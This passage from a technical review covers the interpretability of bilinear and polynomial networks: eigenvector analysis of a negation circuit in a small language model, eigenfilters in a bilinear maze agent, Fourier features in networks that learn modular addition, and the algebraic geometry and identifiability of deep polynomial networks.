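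The formula is approximate only because the input SAE does not reconstruct x perfectly, and no B̃_abc includes the part it misses. The model also normalises activations before each MLP, which rescales all the interactions by the same factor on a given input.

### A circuit for negation

The team's main example is the word "not", which reverses the sentiment of the word that should come next. After a story describes a dangerous ladder, "it was" should be followed by a negative word, and "it was not" by a positive one, such as "safe".

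Two output latents in layer 4 handle this. Both are active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the scores of good words like "safe" and "nice", which leads to text such as "not safe" or "not nice", so Pearce and colleagues call it *not-good*. The other, *not-bad*, raises the scores of words like "hurt" and "sad". Their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.975, so the two latents are effectively opposite ends of one axis.

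The strongest interactions for *not-good* pair a latent for negation with a latent for something bad, such as dangerous actions, breakages or sad endings. Neither kind interacts noticeably with itself, so both have to be present, as in a logical AND. A latent for positive sentiment interacts with negation in the opposite direction and lowers *not-good*. These interactions are well above the typical size, since interactions between different latents have a standard deviation of 0.004.

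The eigenvalues fit this account. The interaction matrix for *not-good* has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66. For a pure product such as x₁x₂, the two would be exactly equal in size. Let s stand for bad sentiment and n for negation, and suppose that the eigenvectors lie exactly along their sum and difference. Then

0.62 ((s + n)/√2)² − 0.66 ((s − n)/√2)² = 1.28 sn − 0.02 s² − 0.02 n²

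With s = n = 1 the result is 1.24. If only one of them is 1 and the other is 0, the result is −0.02. The real latents are less tidy, but they follow the same pattern. The sentiment latents activate both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel, and adding a negation latent strengthens the positive eigenvector. (In one passage the paper calls these latents positive, but its example texts are clearly about bad things.)

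An approximation that uses only these two eigenvectors and drops the other 510 has a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's actual activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the latent is active. Squaring these correlations shows that the approximation accounts for about 44 per cent of the variation overall and 58 per cent on active inputs. The AND is therefore the largest identifiable part of what drives *not-good*, but much of the variation comes from elsewhere.

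Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. They also did not remove it from the model to see whether "safe" became less likely after "not". In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) interpreted SAE latents in two ordinary language models, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, from weights, without activation data. They did test their claims by ablation, which means disabling a component and observing what changes.

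### How typical is the circuit?

To find out whether other latents are similarly simple, Pearce and colleagues tested the output latents of three bilinear transformers, each at a layer about two thirds of the way through. One was the 6-layer TinyStories model. The other two were trained on web text and had 12 layers (162 million parameters) and 16 layers (335 million parameters). For each latent, they approximated its activation using its top few eigenvectors, then measured how well the approximation correlated with the actual activation on inputs where the latent was active.

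The average correlation was about 0.65 with a single eigenvector and rose steadily with more. With two, most latents (69 per cent, according to one version of the paper) had a correlation above 0.75. This is better evidence than the negation circuit because nobody selected the latents, and it extends to models ten times the size.

The test leaves out inputs on which a latent is inactive. It would therefore miss errors in an approximation that follows the latent closely when active but gives large values when the latent should be zero. When the team included all inputs, measuring the latent before the SAE discards small values, the correlations were generally lower. They attribute this to the many inputs with low activations, which they regard as less meaningful.

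The result also depends heavily on how long the SAE is trained. The team trained five SAEs on the output of one MLP in the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. These SAEs had 16 latents per coordinate instead of four. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 for the shortest run to 0.28, 0.42, 0.52 and 0.59 for the longer ones. The usual measures of SAE quality barely changed, with the normalised reconstruction error falling only from 0.17 to 0.15.

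The MLP's weights were the same in all five cases, and only the directions changed. So calling a layer low-rank makes little sense without specifying the directions, which come from an SAE trained on a dataset. Each SAE in the main paper was trained on about 150 million tokens. If those tokens don't include some kind of text, the dictionary may be missing the directions that matter for it, and studying the weights along the available directions will not recover them.

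The correlation of 0.17 is also encouraging, because it shows that a poor choice of directions can give a low correlation, so the method does not automatically produce the high correlations seen elsewhere. Longer training may bring the SAE closer to directions that the layer really computes, and Pearce and colleagues see signs of this. If they are right, low rank could be used to test an SAE in a way that reconstruction error cannot. But the correlation was still rising when the longest run ended, and its final value was below the 0.65 that one eigenvector reached in the main test.

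### Bilinear convolutions

Oozeer and colleagues applied the approach to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Their agents play ProcGen, a set of simple video games that generate a new level each time. In the Maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese.

The agent sees the game as an image and processes it mainly with convolutions. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position of an image. Its input has several channels, each a grid of numbers. The first channels hold colours, and later ones hold whatever the network has learned to compute. For a filter that covers K by K positions in n channels, flatten the patch of input under it into a vector x with nK² numbers. Each output channel of an ordinary convolution is then a weighted sum u · x, which usually goes through ReLU. A bilinear convolution uses two filters and multiplies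 the results:

output at one position = (u · x)(v · x) = x^T (u v^T) x

This is the formula for a neuron in a bilinear layer, applied separately to each patch. Each direction in the space of output channels therefore has an interaction matrix with nK² rows and columns. Oozeer and colleagues call the matrix's eigenvectors eigenfilters, because each has the shape of a patch and can slide across the image like any other filter.

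They started from IMPALA, a standard architecture for such agents, and removed some of its convolutions. They then trained a ReLU version and a bilinear version, which they call Bimpala, on the easy setting of four games: Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball. Bimpala matched the ReLU agent and did better in some games. The paper gives learning curves but no table of final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. The curves generally show Bimpala learning faster and reaching a higher return, the total reward in a game. It was worse than the ReLU agent at predicting its own returns.

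The comparison shows that bilinear convolutions can learn these games, but it is weak evidence for which of the two designs is better. The baseline is a reduced IMPALA, and each bilinear convolution has two filters where the ReLU version has one. The paper does not describe any adjustment for the extra parameters.

### From a cheese probe to eigenfilters

The output channels of a convolution have no labels, so Oozeer and colleagues used a linear probe to supply a direction. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether something is present from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. They trained probes on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one particular position and 2,000 with no cheese. With a probe, the analyst names the concept in advance instead of having to interpret directions found by an SAE.

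A probe has one weight for every channel at every position, but a convolution needs a direction in channel space alone. To separate the two, the team arranged the weights as a matrix M with a row for each channel and a column for each position, and applied a singular value decomposition:

M = Σ_j σ_j s_j p_j^T

Each s_j is a mixture of channels, each p_j is a map of positions, and σ_j measures the size of the term. The mixture s_j can serve as the output direction of the preceding bilinear convolution. If that direction has eigenfilters f_ji with eigenvalues λ_ji, the product σ_j λ_ji measures how much each eigenfilter contributes to the probe.

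For the largest component, the top positive eigenfilter responded to various patterns in the maze but most strongly to the cheese. The top negative eigenfilter reduced the response to the other patterns without erasing the response to the cheese, so together they form a cheese detector. A probe alone can show where this signal is, but cannot show how the layer produces it.

The largest component accounts for only 30 per cent of the variance in the probe's weights, and 16 components are needed to reach 90 per cent.

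Another difficulty is that the probes worked much less well on the output of a bilinear convolution alone than on the output of a full residual block, which adds the convolution's result to the block's input. The team used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of cheeses it finds. Probes on the block outputs scored at least 99.88 out of 100, while probes on the convolution outputs scored between 0 and 69. Answering "cheese" every time would score about 67 on an evenly split set of mazes.

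Most of the readable information about the cheese seems to pass through the blocks via the residual addition rather than come from the bilinear convolutions. Probes on the network's first convolution already scored 99.88, which is unsurprising because the cheese is visible in the image and always in the same place. An eigenfilter explains what a convolution adds to the signal, which may be only a small part of the signal here.

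### Does the agent use what the probe finds?

A probe can detect information that a network never uses. Oozeer and colleagues set out to deal with this by testing the probe causally, and they say that their results demonstrate its causal relevance. They ran the agent on 20 fixed mazes with a limit of 200 steps each, and removed eigenfilters to see how its play changed:

- With the last bilinear convolution disabled, the agent still solved the mazes but took more steps on average.
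- With every bilinear convolution disabled, it failed.
- With one eigenfilter left for each output channel in every bilinear convolution, it solved the mazes but made some wrong moves.
- With two left for each channel, its performance recovered fully.

A single output channel, like a single neuron in a bilinear layer, has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping two eigenfilters leaves the layer exactly as it was. The algebra therefore guarantees full recovery with two eigenfilters. Neither this recovery nor the paper's observation that single channels have only two nonzero eigenvalues is evidence about what the agent has learned. The result with one eigenfilter is informative, because the agent lost part of each layer and could still finish the maze.

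These ablations show that the agent needs its convolutions, but they don't show whether it uses the direction that the cheese probe found. The team removed eigenfilters of individual channels, while the cheese detector belongs to a mixture of channels derived from the probe. A direct test would remove the eigenfilters for the probe's direction and check whether the mouse still heads for the cheese, with a randomly chosen direction as a control.

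*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test of this more direct kind on an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The researchers used the vectors their probes had learned to alter the agent's internal state, which made it form and carry out worse plans. Researchers have also steered maze agents that have no bilinear layers. *Understanding and controlling a maze solving policy* reports how far changing an agent's internal representation of its goal can redirect it. According to *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, adding the same number across a single channel can completely change which target an agent pursues.

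Causal control therefore does not require bilinear layers. Their advantage would be that they let researchers trace how the agent computes the signal that such interventions change. The cheese eigenfilters are a first, partial attempt to do this.

Oozeer and colleagues had a firmer result where they needed no probe. The agent's possible actions are labelled outputs, like the digits, so each action supplies its own direction for the last bilinear layer. The spectrum for the actions had many sizeable eigenvalues and one very large positive one. Keeping only the top eigenvector for each action preserved a success rate of nearly 100 per cent, which did not follow from the algebra alone. They still struggled to interpret the eigenvectors, because the inputs that activated an eigenvector most strongly were rarely informative. Unlike the pixels of a digit, the layer's inputs had no obvious meaning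 of their own.

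## Modular addition by multiplying circular features

Modular addition is a small arithmetic task whose inputs have obvious meanings, unlike the inputs to the maze agent's layers. Addition modulo p means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p, as on a clock face with p hours. For p = 7, adding 5 and 4 gives 2. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere, and scores all p possible answers. Researchers can write down weights that solve the task exactly, so they can check whether training finds the same ones.

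### A solution by hand

Place each number a on a circle at the angle θ_a = 2πka/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. The number now has two coordinates, cos θ_a and sin θ_a. Adding numbers means adding angles, and full turns drop out just as multiples of p do. The standard formulas for the sum of two angles are

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b

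Every term on the right multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, so a bilinear layer with four neurons can compute both sums. A linear readout then gives answer c the score

cos θ_c cos(θ_a + θ_b) + sin θ_c sin(θ_a + θ_b) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

When p is an odd prime and k is between 1 and p − 1, this is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other answer.

For p = 7 and k = 1, the number 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and the number 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas give (−0.22, 0.97), the position of 2. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 produce the same scores as 3, 2 and 1, so there are only three distinct frequencies to use.

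| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 only | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Sum for k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but only by about 0.38 over its neighbours. With all three, it scores 3 and every other answer scores −½, a margin of 3.5. The gap between the one-frequency and all-frequency margins grows with p. For p = 97, the margin is about 0.002 with one frequency and 48.5 with all 48.

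Most research on this task uses neurons that square one weighted sum instead of multiplying two. A squaring neuron is a bilinear neuron whose two weight vectors are equal, and two squaring neurons can compute any product, since (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. The four products per frequency therefore need eight squaring neurons, and all (p − 1)/2 frequencies need 4(p − 1) neurons, or 24 for p = 7.

### Why waves are the natural directions

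The interaction matrix for one answer c contains a p by p table of interactions between the two numbers. In the solution above, the entry for a and b depends only on a + b. With a single frequency, and ω = 2πk/p, the table is

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a − c/2)) cos(ω(b − c/2)) − sin(ω(a − c/2)) sin(ω(b − c/2))

This is already an eigendecomposition. One eigenvector is a cosine wave centred on c/2, with eigenvalue p/2, and the other is a sine wave with eigenvalue −p/2. Both waves repeat a whole number of times between 0 and p, which makes them Fourier waves.

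When all frequencies have equal strength, the eigenvalues coincide and the waves are no longer the only possible eigenvectors. For answer c, any pattern f that averages to zero and satisfies f(a) = f(c − a) is then an eigenvector, even if it is not a wave. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) similarly notes that the zero-average functions of a + b form a (p − 1)-dimensional space, which can be built equally well from Fourier waves or from one indicator per answer. The waves stand out again when the same directions must work for every answer, because only the cosine and sine of a shared frequency stay together in all p matrices. Decomposing a single answer's matrix could therefore miss them, even in this ideal case.

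A perfect score also does not prove that a network uses waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues construct a squaring network that gets every answer right by acting as a look-up table. It has two neurons for each pair (a, b), and the difference of their squares responds only to that pair. For p = 97 this takes 18,818 neurons instead of 384.

### What trained networks contain

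Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave explicit weights for a two-layer squaring network. Each neuron has one frequency k and three cosine waves, one for each input number and one for the answer:

(cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂))² cos(ωc + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂

Expanding the square gives the wanted wave in a + b and unwanted waves in 2a, 2b and a − b. The condition on the phases φ aligns the wanted wave across neurons. The unwanted waves have random phases and largely cancel. This cancellation is more complete in wider networks but not exact, so the solution is approximate. In the hand-constructed solution, the eight neurons per frequency satisfy the same condition, and their phases make the unwanted waves cancel exactly.

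Gromov also trained such networks. In one run, a network trained by plain gradient descent on 49 per cent of the pairs first memorised them and only much later began to get the remaining pairs right, a delay known as grokking. In a single run in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), a squaring network adding modulo 17 learned its training pairs in about 400 steps but needed about 10,500 to reach 90 per cent accuracy on the others.

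The trained weights were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around zero. Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula with random phases, presumably because training can adjust the phases. Gromov calls this "complete interpretability", which is a little strong, since he measured the trained weights to be less concentrated on single frequencies than the formula's. He attributes the gap to noise.

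The same structure appears in ReLU networks, which don't square anything. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on the complete addition table for p = 23. Each neuron's weights fitted a cosine of a single frequency almost perfectly, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. The team then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining the network. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with x², x⁴ or the absolute value, but fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance, with x or x³. This is because ReLU(x) = ½(x + |x|). The linear half cancels across neurons, and the remaining half is symmetric, like a square. A quadratic function therefore describes an ordinary ReLU network well on this task.

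Their network uses the same weights for both input numbers, so φ₁ = φ₂ and the unwanted waves in 2a and 2b line up too. For an idealised squaring network with perfectly balanced phases, He and colleagues proved that this produces false peaks at the answers 2a and 2b, half as high as the true one. The correct answer still scores highest, but the false peaks halve its margin. In the example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer scores 2.5 (up to a common factor), the answers 3 and 1 score 0.75, and the rest score −1.

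### Why training finds them

Morwani and colleagues explain the waves as a result of maximizing the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong answer on the pair of inputs where that gap is smallest. Larger weights widen the gap automatically, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same overall size, measured as the cube root of the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. The theorem covers squaring networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the complete addition table. In every such network with the largest possible margin, each neuron consists of three cosines of the same frequency that satisfy Gromov's phase condition, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

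The proof works because a neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three waves' strengths, while the size limit applies to the sum of the squared strengths. A neuron that divides its weights equally between two frequencies therefore contributes 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 71 per cent, of what it would contribute using only one.

The largest margin is √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)), or about 0.017 for p = 7. The 24 squaring neurons in the hand-built solution reach exactly this value when scaled to size 1, while the look-up table reaches about 0.008 when scaled to maximize its margin.

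An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues connects this to training. As the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the networks that minimise the training objective approach the largest margin. Gradient descent might not find those networks, so Morwani and colleagues go further than the theorem when they write that solutions like the look-up table have a lower margin "and thus are not reached by training". Their experiments do support this claim. Squaring networks trained modulo 71 with the matching penalty approached the predicted margin, and nearly every neuron had a single frequency. ReLU networks trained with an ordinary penalty had about 90 per cent of each neuron's strength at one frequency.

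He and colleagues instead follow each neuron during training, starting from a random mixture of all frequencies. If the starting weights are small and the neuron squares its input, each frequency initially grows independently of the others. A frequency grows faster the stronger it already is and the closer its phases are to satisfying the condition, so the one with the best initial combination of strength and phases comes to dominate the neuron. The proof covers this early stage. For grokking, where only some pairs are available for training, their account is based on measurements. The network first memorises the training pairs using neurons that still mix frequencies, and weight decay later removes the weaker frequencies.

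*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same team, extends the proof to any finite group. A group is a set with a rule for combining two elements, such as the shuffles of a deck of cards, and the order of combination may matter. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements, and it is irreducible if it cannot be broken down into smaller representations. For modular addition, the irreducible representations are rotations of the circle, one for each frequency. The paper proves that, from almost any random start, each squaring neuron settles on one irreducible representation and its mirror image. The neuron's coefficients in those representations form rank-one matrices.

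The proof assumes a simplified loss that is accurate while the scores are small. It also assumes that the directions of the weights are trained first and their scale afterwards. The team showed that simplified and true training stay close for any fixed time if the initial scale is small enough, but the theorem describes the limit of infinite time. They proved that wide enough networks get every answer right for groups in which the order of combination doesn't matter, but they have only experiments for other groups.

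Two related studies observed squaring networks learning their components in sequence. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) encoded the numbers as a mixture of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the strongest first. In *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), recurrent networks, which process inputs one after another, learned irreducible representations one at a time.

The theorems about margins and single neurons assume that the network sees the complete table, so they explain its features but not why it would get an unseen pair right. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network needs a constant fraction of all pairs to generalise early in training, while it still behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The paper also proves that squaring networks with bounded weights can generalise from a smaller fraction.

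### How much depends on the architecture and the task

Circular features also appear in networks without multiplicative layers, but the architecture affects the shape of the waves. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that ReLU networks tend towards square waves, which alternate between two values. In networks with hand-set weights, accuracy was highest with square input waves for ReLU and with cosines for squaring. A square wave has about 81 per cent of its power at its main frequency, so the 90 per cent that Morwani's team measured would fit a shape between a square wave and a cosine. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) shows that ReLU networks can also approximate the exact solution by replacing each square with eight ReLU neurons, with an error of at most 1/49.

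Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for bilinear layers in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*. They trained several architectures on addition modulo 97 and used entropy to measure how evenly the power in each answer's table of scores is spread over Fourier components. Raising e to the entropy gives the effective number of components. The exact solution has an entropy of ln 97 ≈ 4.57, or 97 components. Bilinear networks reached about 3.5, or 33 components, while ReLU networks stayed below 2, or fewer than 8 components.

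Nema and colleagues conclude from this that the ReLU networks memorise a few isolated frequencies, but entropy cannot show that. In the example with p = 7, a network with one frequency has an entropy of about 0.69 and still gets every pair right. Noise can also raise entropy, which is how they explain the high value for tanh networks. The result does suggest that their bilinear networks spread the task over more frequencies. They also argue mathematically that bilinear training keeps separate components from mixing, but their derivation assumes that the learned matrix is already aligned with the target's components.

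The larger restriction is that the task has an exact symmetry, since adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b never changes the answer. This symmetry makes Fourier waves the right directions. Most data have no comparable symmetry, and Nema and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to unstructured perceptual tasks. Even within modular arithmetic, Gromov found that accuracy on n³ + nm² + m never rose above 1 per cent for unseen pairs. Language models show similar features when they do arithmetic, according to *Alternating Gradient Flows*, but arithmetic also has this kind of structure.

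Researchers also knew how to order the inputs to make the patterns visible. Multiplication modulo a prime has a circular structure, because every nonzero number is a power of a single number and multiplying adds the exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. A smooth wave along that sequence looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order. Gromov's networks learned multiplication in 2023, but he had no formula for the weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) supplied one. For a layer inside a language model, nobody knows the right order for the inputs, or whether one exists.

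## Which functions a stack of polynomial layers can represent

The networks for modular addition needed only one layer of multiplication, and the studies of the language model and the maze agent analysed one layer at a time. In a stack of bilinear layers, the degree doubles with each layer, because each layer multiplies pairs of the previous layer's outputs. The first layer's outputs are quadratic in the input, the second layer's have degree 4, and those of layer L have degree 2^L. Without biases, every term has exactly this degree. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* argues that networks without biases generalise poorly, because real problems often depend on terms of lower degree.

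That paper's main example has three bilinear layers of width 256. Each layer has two matrices of 256² weights, for a total of about 400,000. A general polynomial of degree up to 8 in 256 variables has about 5 × 10¹⁴ coefficients for each output, or more than a billion for every weight, so training cannot set the coefficients independently. The polynomials that the stack can compute form a curved set of much lower dimension within the space of all polynomials up to that degree, and training can only move within this set. Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues (2025), in *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*, call such a set a neuromanifold and the study of its shape neuroalgebraic geometry.

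### A small case

The same thing happens in networks small enough to work out by hand. Take two inputs and neurons that square a weighted sum, in layers of width 2, 2 and 1. The first layer forms two weighted sums of the inputs, l₁ and l₂, and squares them. The second layer forms two weighted sums of those squares and squares them again. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

y = c₁(b₁₁l₁² + b₁₂l₂²)² + c₂(b₂₁l₁² + b₂₂l₂²)² = A l₁⁴ + B l₁²l₂² + C l₂⁴

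The output has this form whatever the weights. Massarenti and Mella (2025), in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*, also write the network out in terms of x₁ and x₂. Each coefficient in this expansion is a polynomial of degree 7 in the weights, so the set of reachable functions is generally curved.

The network has ten weights, but the family of functions has only five dimensions. The sums l₁ and l₂ have four coefficients between them, and A, B and C add three more. Two of these seven numbers are redundant, because doubling l₁ has no effect if A is divided by 16 and B by 4, and l₂ can be rescaled in the same way. A quartic form in two variables, meaning a polynomial whose terms all have degree 4, also has five coefficients, so the family has full dimension.

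Even with full dimension, the network cannot compute every quartic form. The formula is quadratic in l₁² and l₂², so its linear factors come in pairs, l₁ + t l₂ and l₁ − t l₂ (where t may be complex), and no factor can appear exactly three times, as x₁ does in x₁³x₂. The network can approximate x₁³x₂ arbitrarily closely but cannot compute it exactly. Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, proved that doubling the hidden widths of any network with full dimension lets it compute every form of its degree.

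Five of the ten weights are therefore redundant. Four of the redundancies are rescalings, one for each hidden neuron, since multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by s and dividing its outgoing weights by s² leaves the network's output unchanged. The fifth arises because the last squaring layer represents a quadratic function of l₁² and l₂² as a weighted sum of two squares, which can be done in a continuous range of ways. The digit classifier had the same freedom, which is why its eigenvectors were only one of many possible descriptions.

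With more inputs and the same hidden widths, the family quickly falls behind the space around it:

| Inputs | Weights | Dimension of the family | Coefficients of a general quartic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 15 |
| 10 | 26 | 21 | 715 |
| 256 | 518 | 513 | about 183 million |

Every row has five redundancies. With three inputs, the output depends on the input only through l₁ and l₂, so changing the input along some direction never affects the output. The network therefore cannot even approximate x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ to arbitrary accuracy.

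A network with a fixed architecture may be able to compute two functions but not their sum. Kileel and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two squaring neurons and three outputs. All three outputs are combinations of the same two squares, so the 3×3 matrix of their coefficients must have determinant zero. The network can compute the outputs (x₁², x₂², 0) and, with other weights, (0, 0, x₁x₂). It cannot compute their sum, because x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂ cannot all be combinations of the same two squares.

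### Width, dimension and learning

Kileel and colleagues proposed the dimension of this set as a measure of what a network can express. For networks that raise weighted sums to a fixed power, they proved that the dimension is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. The subtraction accounts for the rescalings. The dimension also cannot exceed the number of coefficients. The three-input network above has 12 weights and 4 hidden neurons, which gives a limit of 8, but its dimension is 7 because of the fifth redundancy.

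The proof that networks reach the limit for high enough powers originally assumed a conjecture in algebra, but later work removed the assumption. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, proved that a power of 2d − 1 is enough for a layer with d neurons. They also proved that squaring is enough if the layers never get wider from input to output and there are at least two outputs.

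With n inputs, a hidden layer as narrow as 2n − 2 neurons prevents any sufficiently deep network from reaching full dimension, however wide its other layers are. In computations for two inputs, Kileel and colleagues found that the smallest widths that gave full dimension rose and then fell from layer to layer. For degree 256, one such network had widths 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 8, 8, 4 and 1. They conjectured that this pattern always holds, and *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the question.

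A network of practical size cannot reach full dimension, but this may be an advantage. Massarenti and Mella argue that a network able to produce any polynomial would easily fit noise, so a restricted family is usually better for learning from noisy data. Marchetti and colleagues give a more precise reason. The number of training examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension of the set of functions the network can represent, but only with the logarithm of that set's algebraic degree, which measures how curved it is.

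Kileel and colleagues proved that if the set of functions a network can represent has less than full dimension, it is never convex, so a straight line between two functions in the set can leave it. For any such set, some convex loss function has local minima far worse than the best solution. This does not establish that ordinary training gets stuck in them.

Marchetti and colleagues suggest that the shape of the set of functions a network can represent can also bias training towards simpler functions. A singular point, such as one on a sharp edge or where the set crosses itself, can be the nearest match in the set for an unusually large range of target functions. In several architectures, these points correspond to smaller networks contained in the full one. So far, the argument for this bias is mainly geometric.

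### Polynomials as symmetric tensors

For a single bilinear layer, the symmetric interaction matrix was a unique description of the function. The same is true at any degree. A polynomial f whose terms all have degree n corresponds to exactly one symmetric n-way tensor T, with

f(x) = sum over i₁, …, iₙ of T_{i₁…iₙ} x_{i₁} ⋯ x_{iₙ}

A tensor is symmetric if reordering its indices never changes an entry. The formula that recovers T from the values of f is called polarisation. For degree 2 it is

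x^T Q y = ½ (f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y))

and for higher degrees it combines the values of f at sums of more vectors. The constant 1 that stands in for biases takes care of terms of lower degree. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, point out that the test for single layers therefore extends to whole networks, which compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal.

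In a deep stack, symmetrising each layer separately does not guarantee that networks computing the same function have the same tensor. One network might compute x₁²x₂² by multiplying x₁² by x₂², and another by squaring x₁x₂. After each layer is symmetrised, the first network's four-way tensor has two nonzero entries of ½, at positions 1122 and 2211. The second network's has four entries of ¼, at 1212, 1221, 2112 and 2121. The two tensors become equal only when each is averaged over all orders of the four indices, which gives ⅙ in all six positions.

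The tensor view also explains why squares are a special case. A neuron that computes (w · x)ⁿ has a tensor of rank one, whose entries are products of the entries of w. The output tensor of a layer of such neurons is therefore a sum of rank-one tensors. For n = 2, the same tensor can usually be written as such a sum in many ways, but for n ≥ 3 there is often only one. The polynomial x₁³ + x₂³, for instance, is a sum of two cubes in just one way, apart from their order.

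### What depth adds

A deep network can compute functions that would require an enormous shallow network, even though it has few weights compared with the number of coefficients in the polynomial it computes. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*, proved this for convolutional arithmetic circuits, which alternate weighted sums with products. An image consists of N patches, and M functions turn each patch into M numbers. Each term of a class score is a coefficient times a product of one number from each patch, so the score has M^N coefficients, which form an N-way tensor.

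In the shallow circuit, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in each of the N patches and multiplies the N sums together. The deep circuit multiplies weighted sums from neighbouring patches in pairs, takes weighted sums of the products, and repeats both steps.

For example, suppose the score takes the dot product of the two patches in each neighbouring pair, then multiplies all N/2 dot products. Its coefficients can be arranged in a matrix with a row for each way of choosing one number from every odd-numbered patch, and a column for each way of choosing one from every even-numbered patch. This is an identity matrix of rank M^(N/2). Each hidden unit of the shallow circuit contributes a matrix of rank one, so the shallow circuit needs at least M^(N/2) units. With 16 patches and M = 4, that is at least 65,536 units, while the first layer of the deep circuit needs 32 products,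 four for each pair of patches.

The same is true of almost all deep circuits of this size. A lower rank would require a certain determinant to be zero, and that determinant is a polynomial in the weights. Since it is not zero in the example, it can be zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The shallow circuit also cannot approximate these functions arbitrarily well, because matrices of lower rank cannot come arbitrarily close to one of full rank.

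*Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* (2016) found that convolutional networks with ReLU are weaker in this respect, and suggested that product circuits could outperform them with better training methods. The theorem does not directly apply to bilinear layers, because it concerns circuits that multiply separate patches, while both factors in a bilinear layer receive the whole input. It also does not show whether training finds the functions that need depth, or whether real tasks require them.

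### Whether the function determines the weights

A network is identifiable if its function determines its weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering or rescaling neurons. Identifiability would give an interpreter a reason to prefer one set of patterns to another, which was missing for the digit classifier, because that architecture could not compute the function with any other hidden neurons. Separately trained networks with the same function would also have the same neurons. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* that one could then plug the lower layers of one network into the upper layers of another after only reordering neurons.

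A single layer of two or more squaring neurons with one output is never identifiable, but adding a second output can make it identifiable. Suppose one output is (a · x)² + (b · x)² and the other is (a · x)² + 2(b · x)², where a and b point in different directions. The eigenvectors of either output's matrix are generally combinations of a and b, but a and b are the only two vectors, up to scale, whose squared dot products with x can be combined to give both outputs.

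Usevich and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to deep networks. They proved that a network of pure powers is finitely identifiable if every pair of neighbouring layers would be identifiable as a separate network whose number of inputs is reduced to the narrowest width up to that point. A network is finitely identifiable if, for almost all weights, only finitely many essentially different sets of weights give the same function. They also handled biases by treating the constant input as an extra neuron. A squaring network with width 256 throughout, biases and ten outputs meets their conditions.

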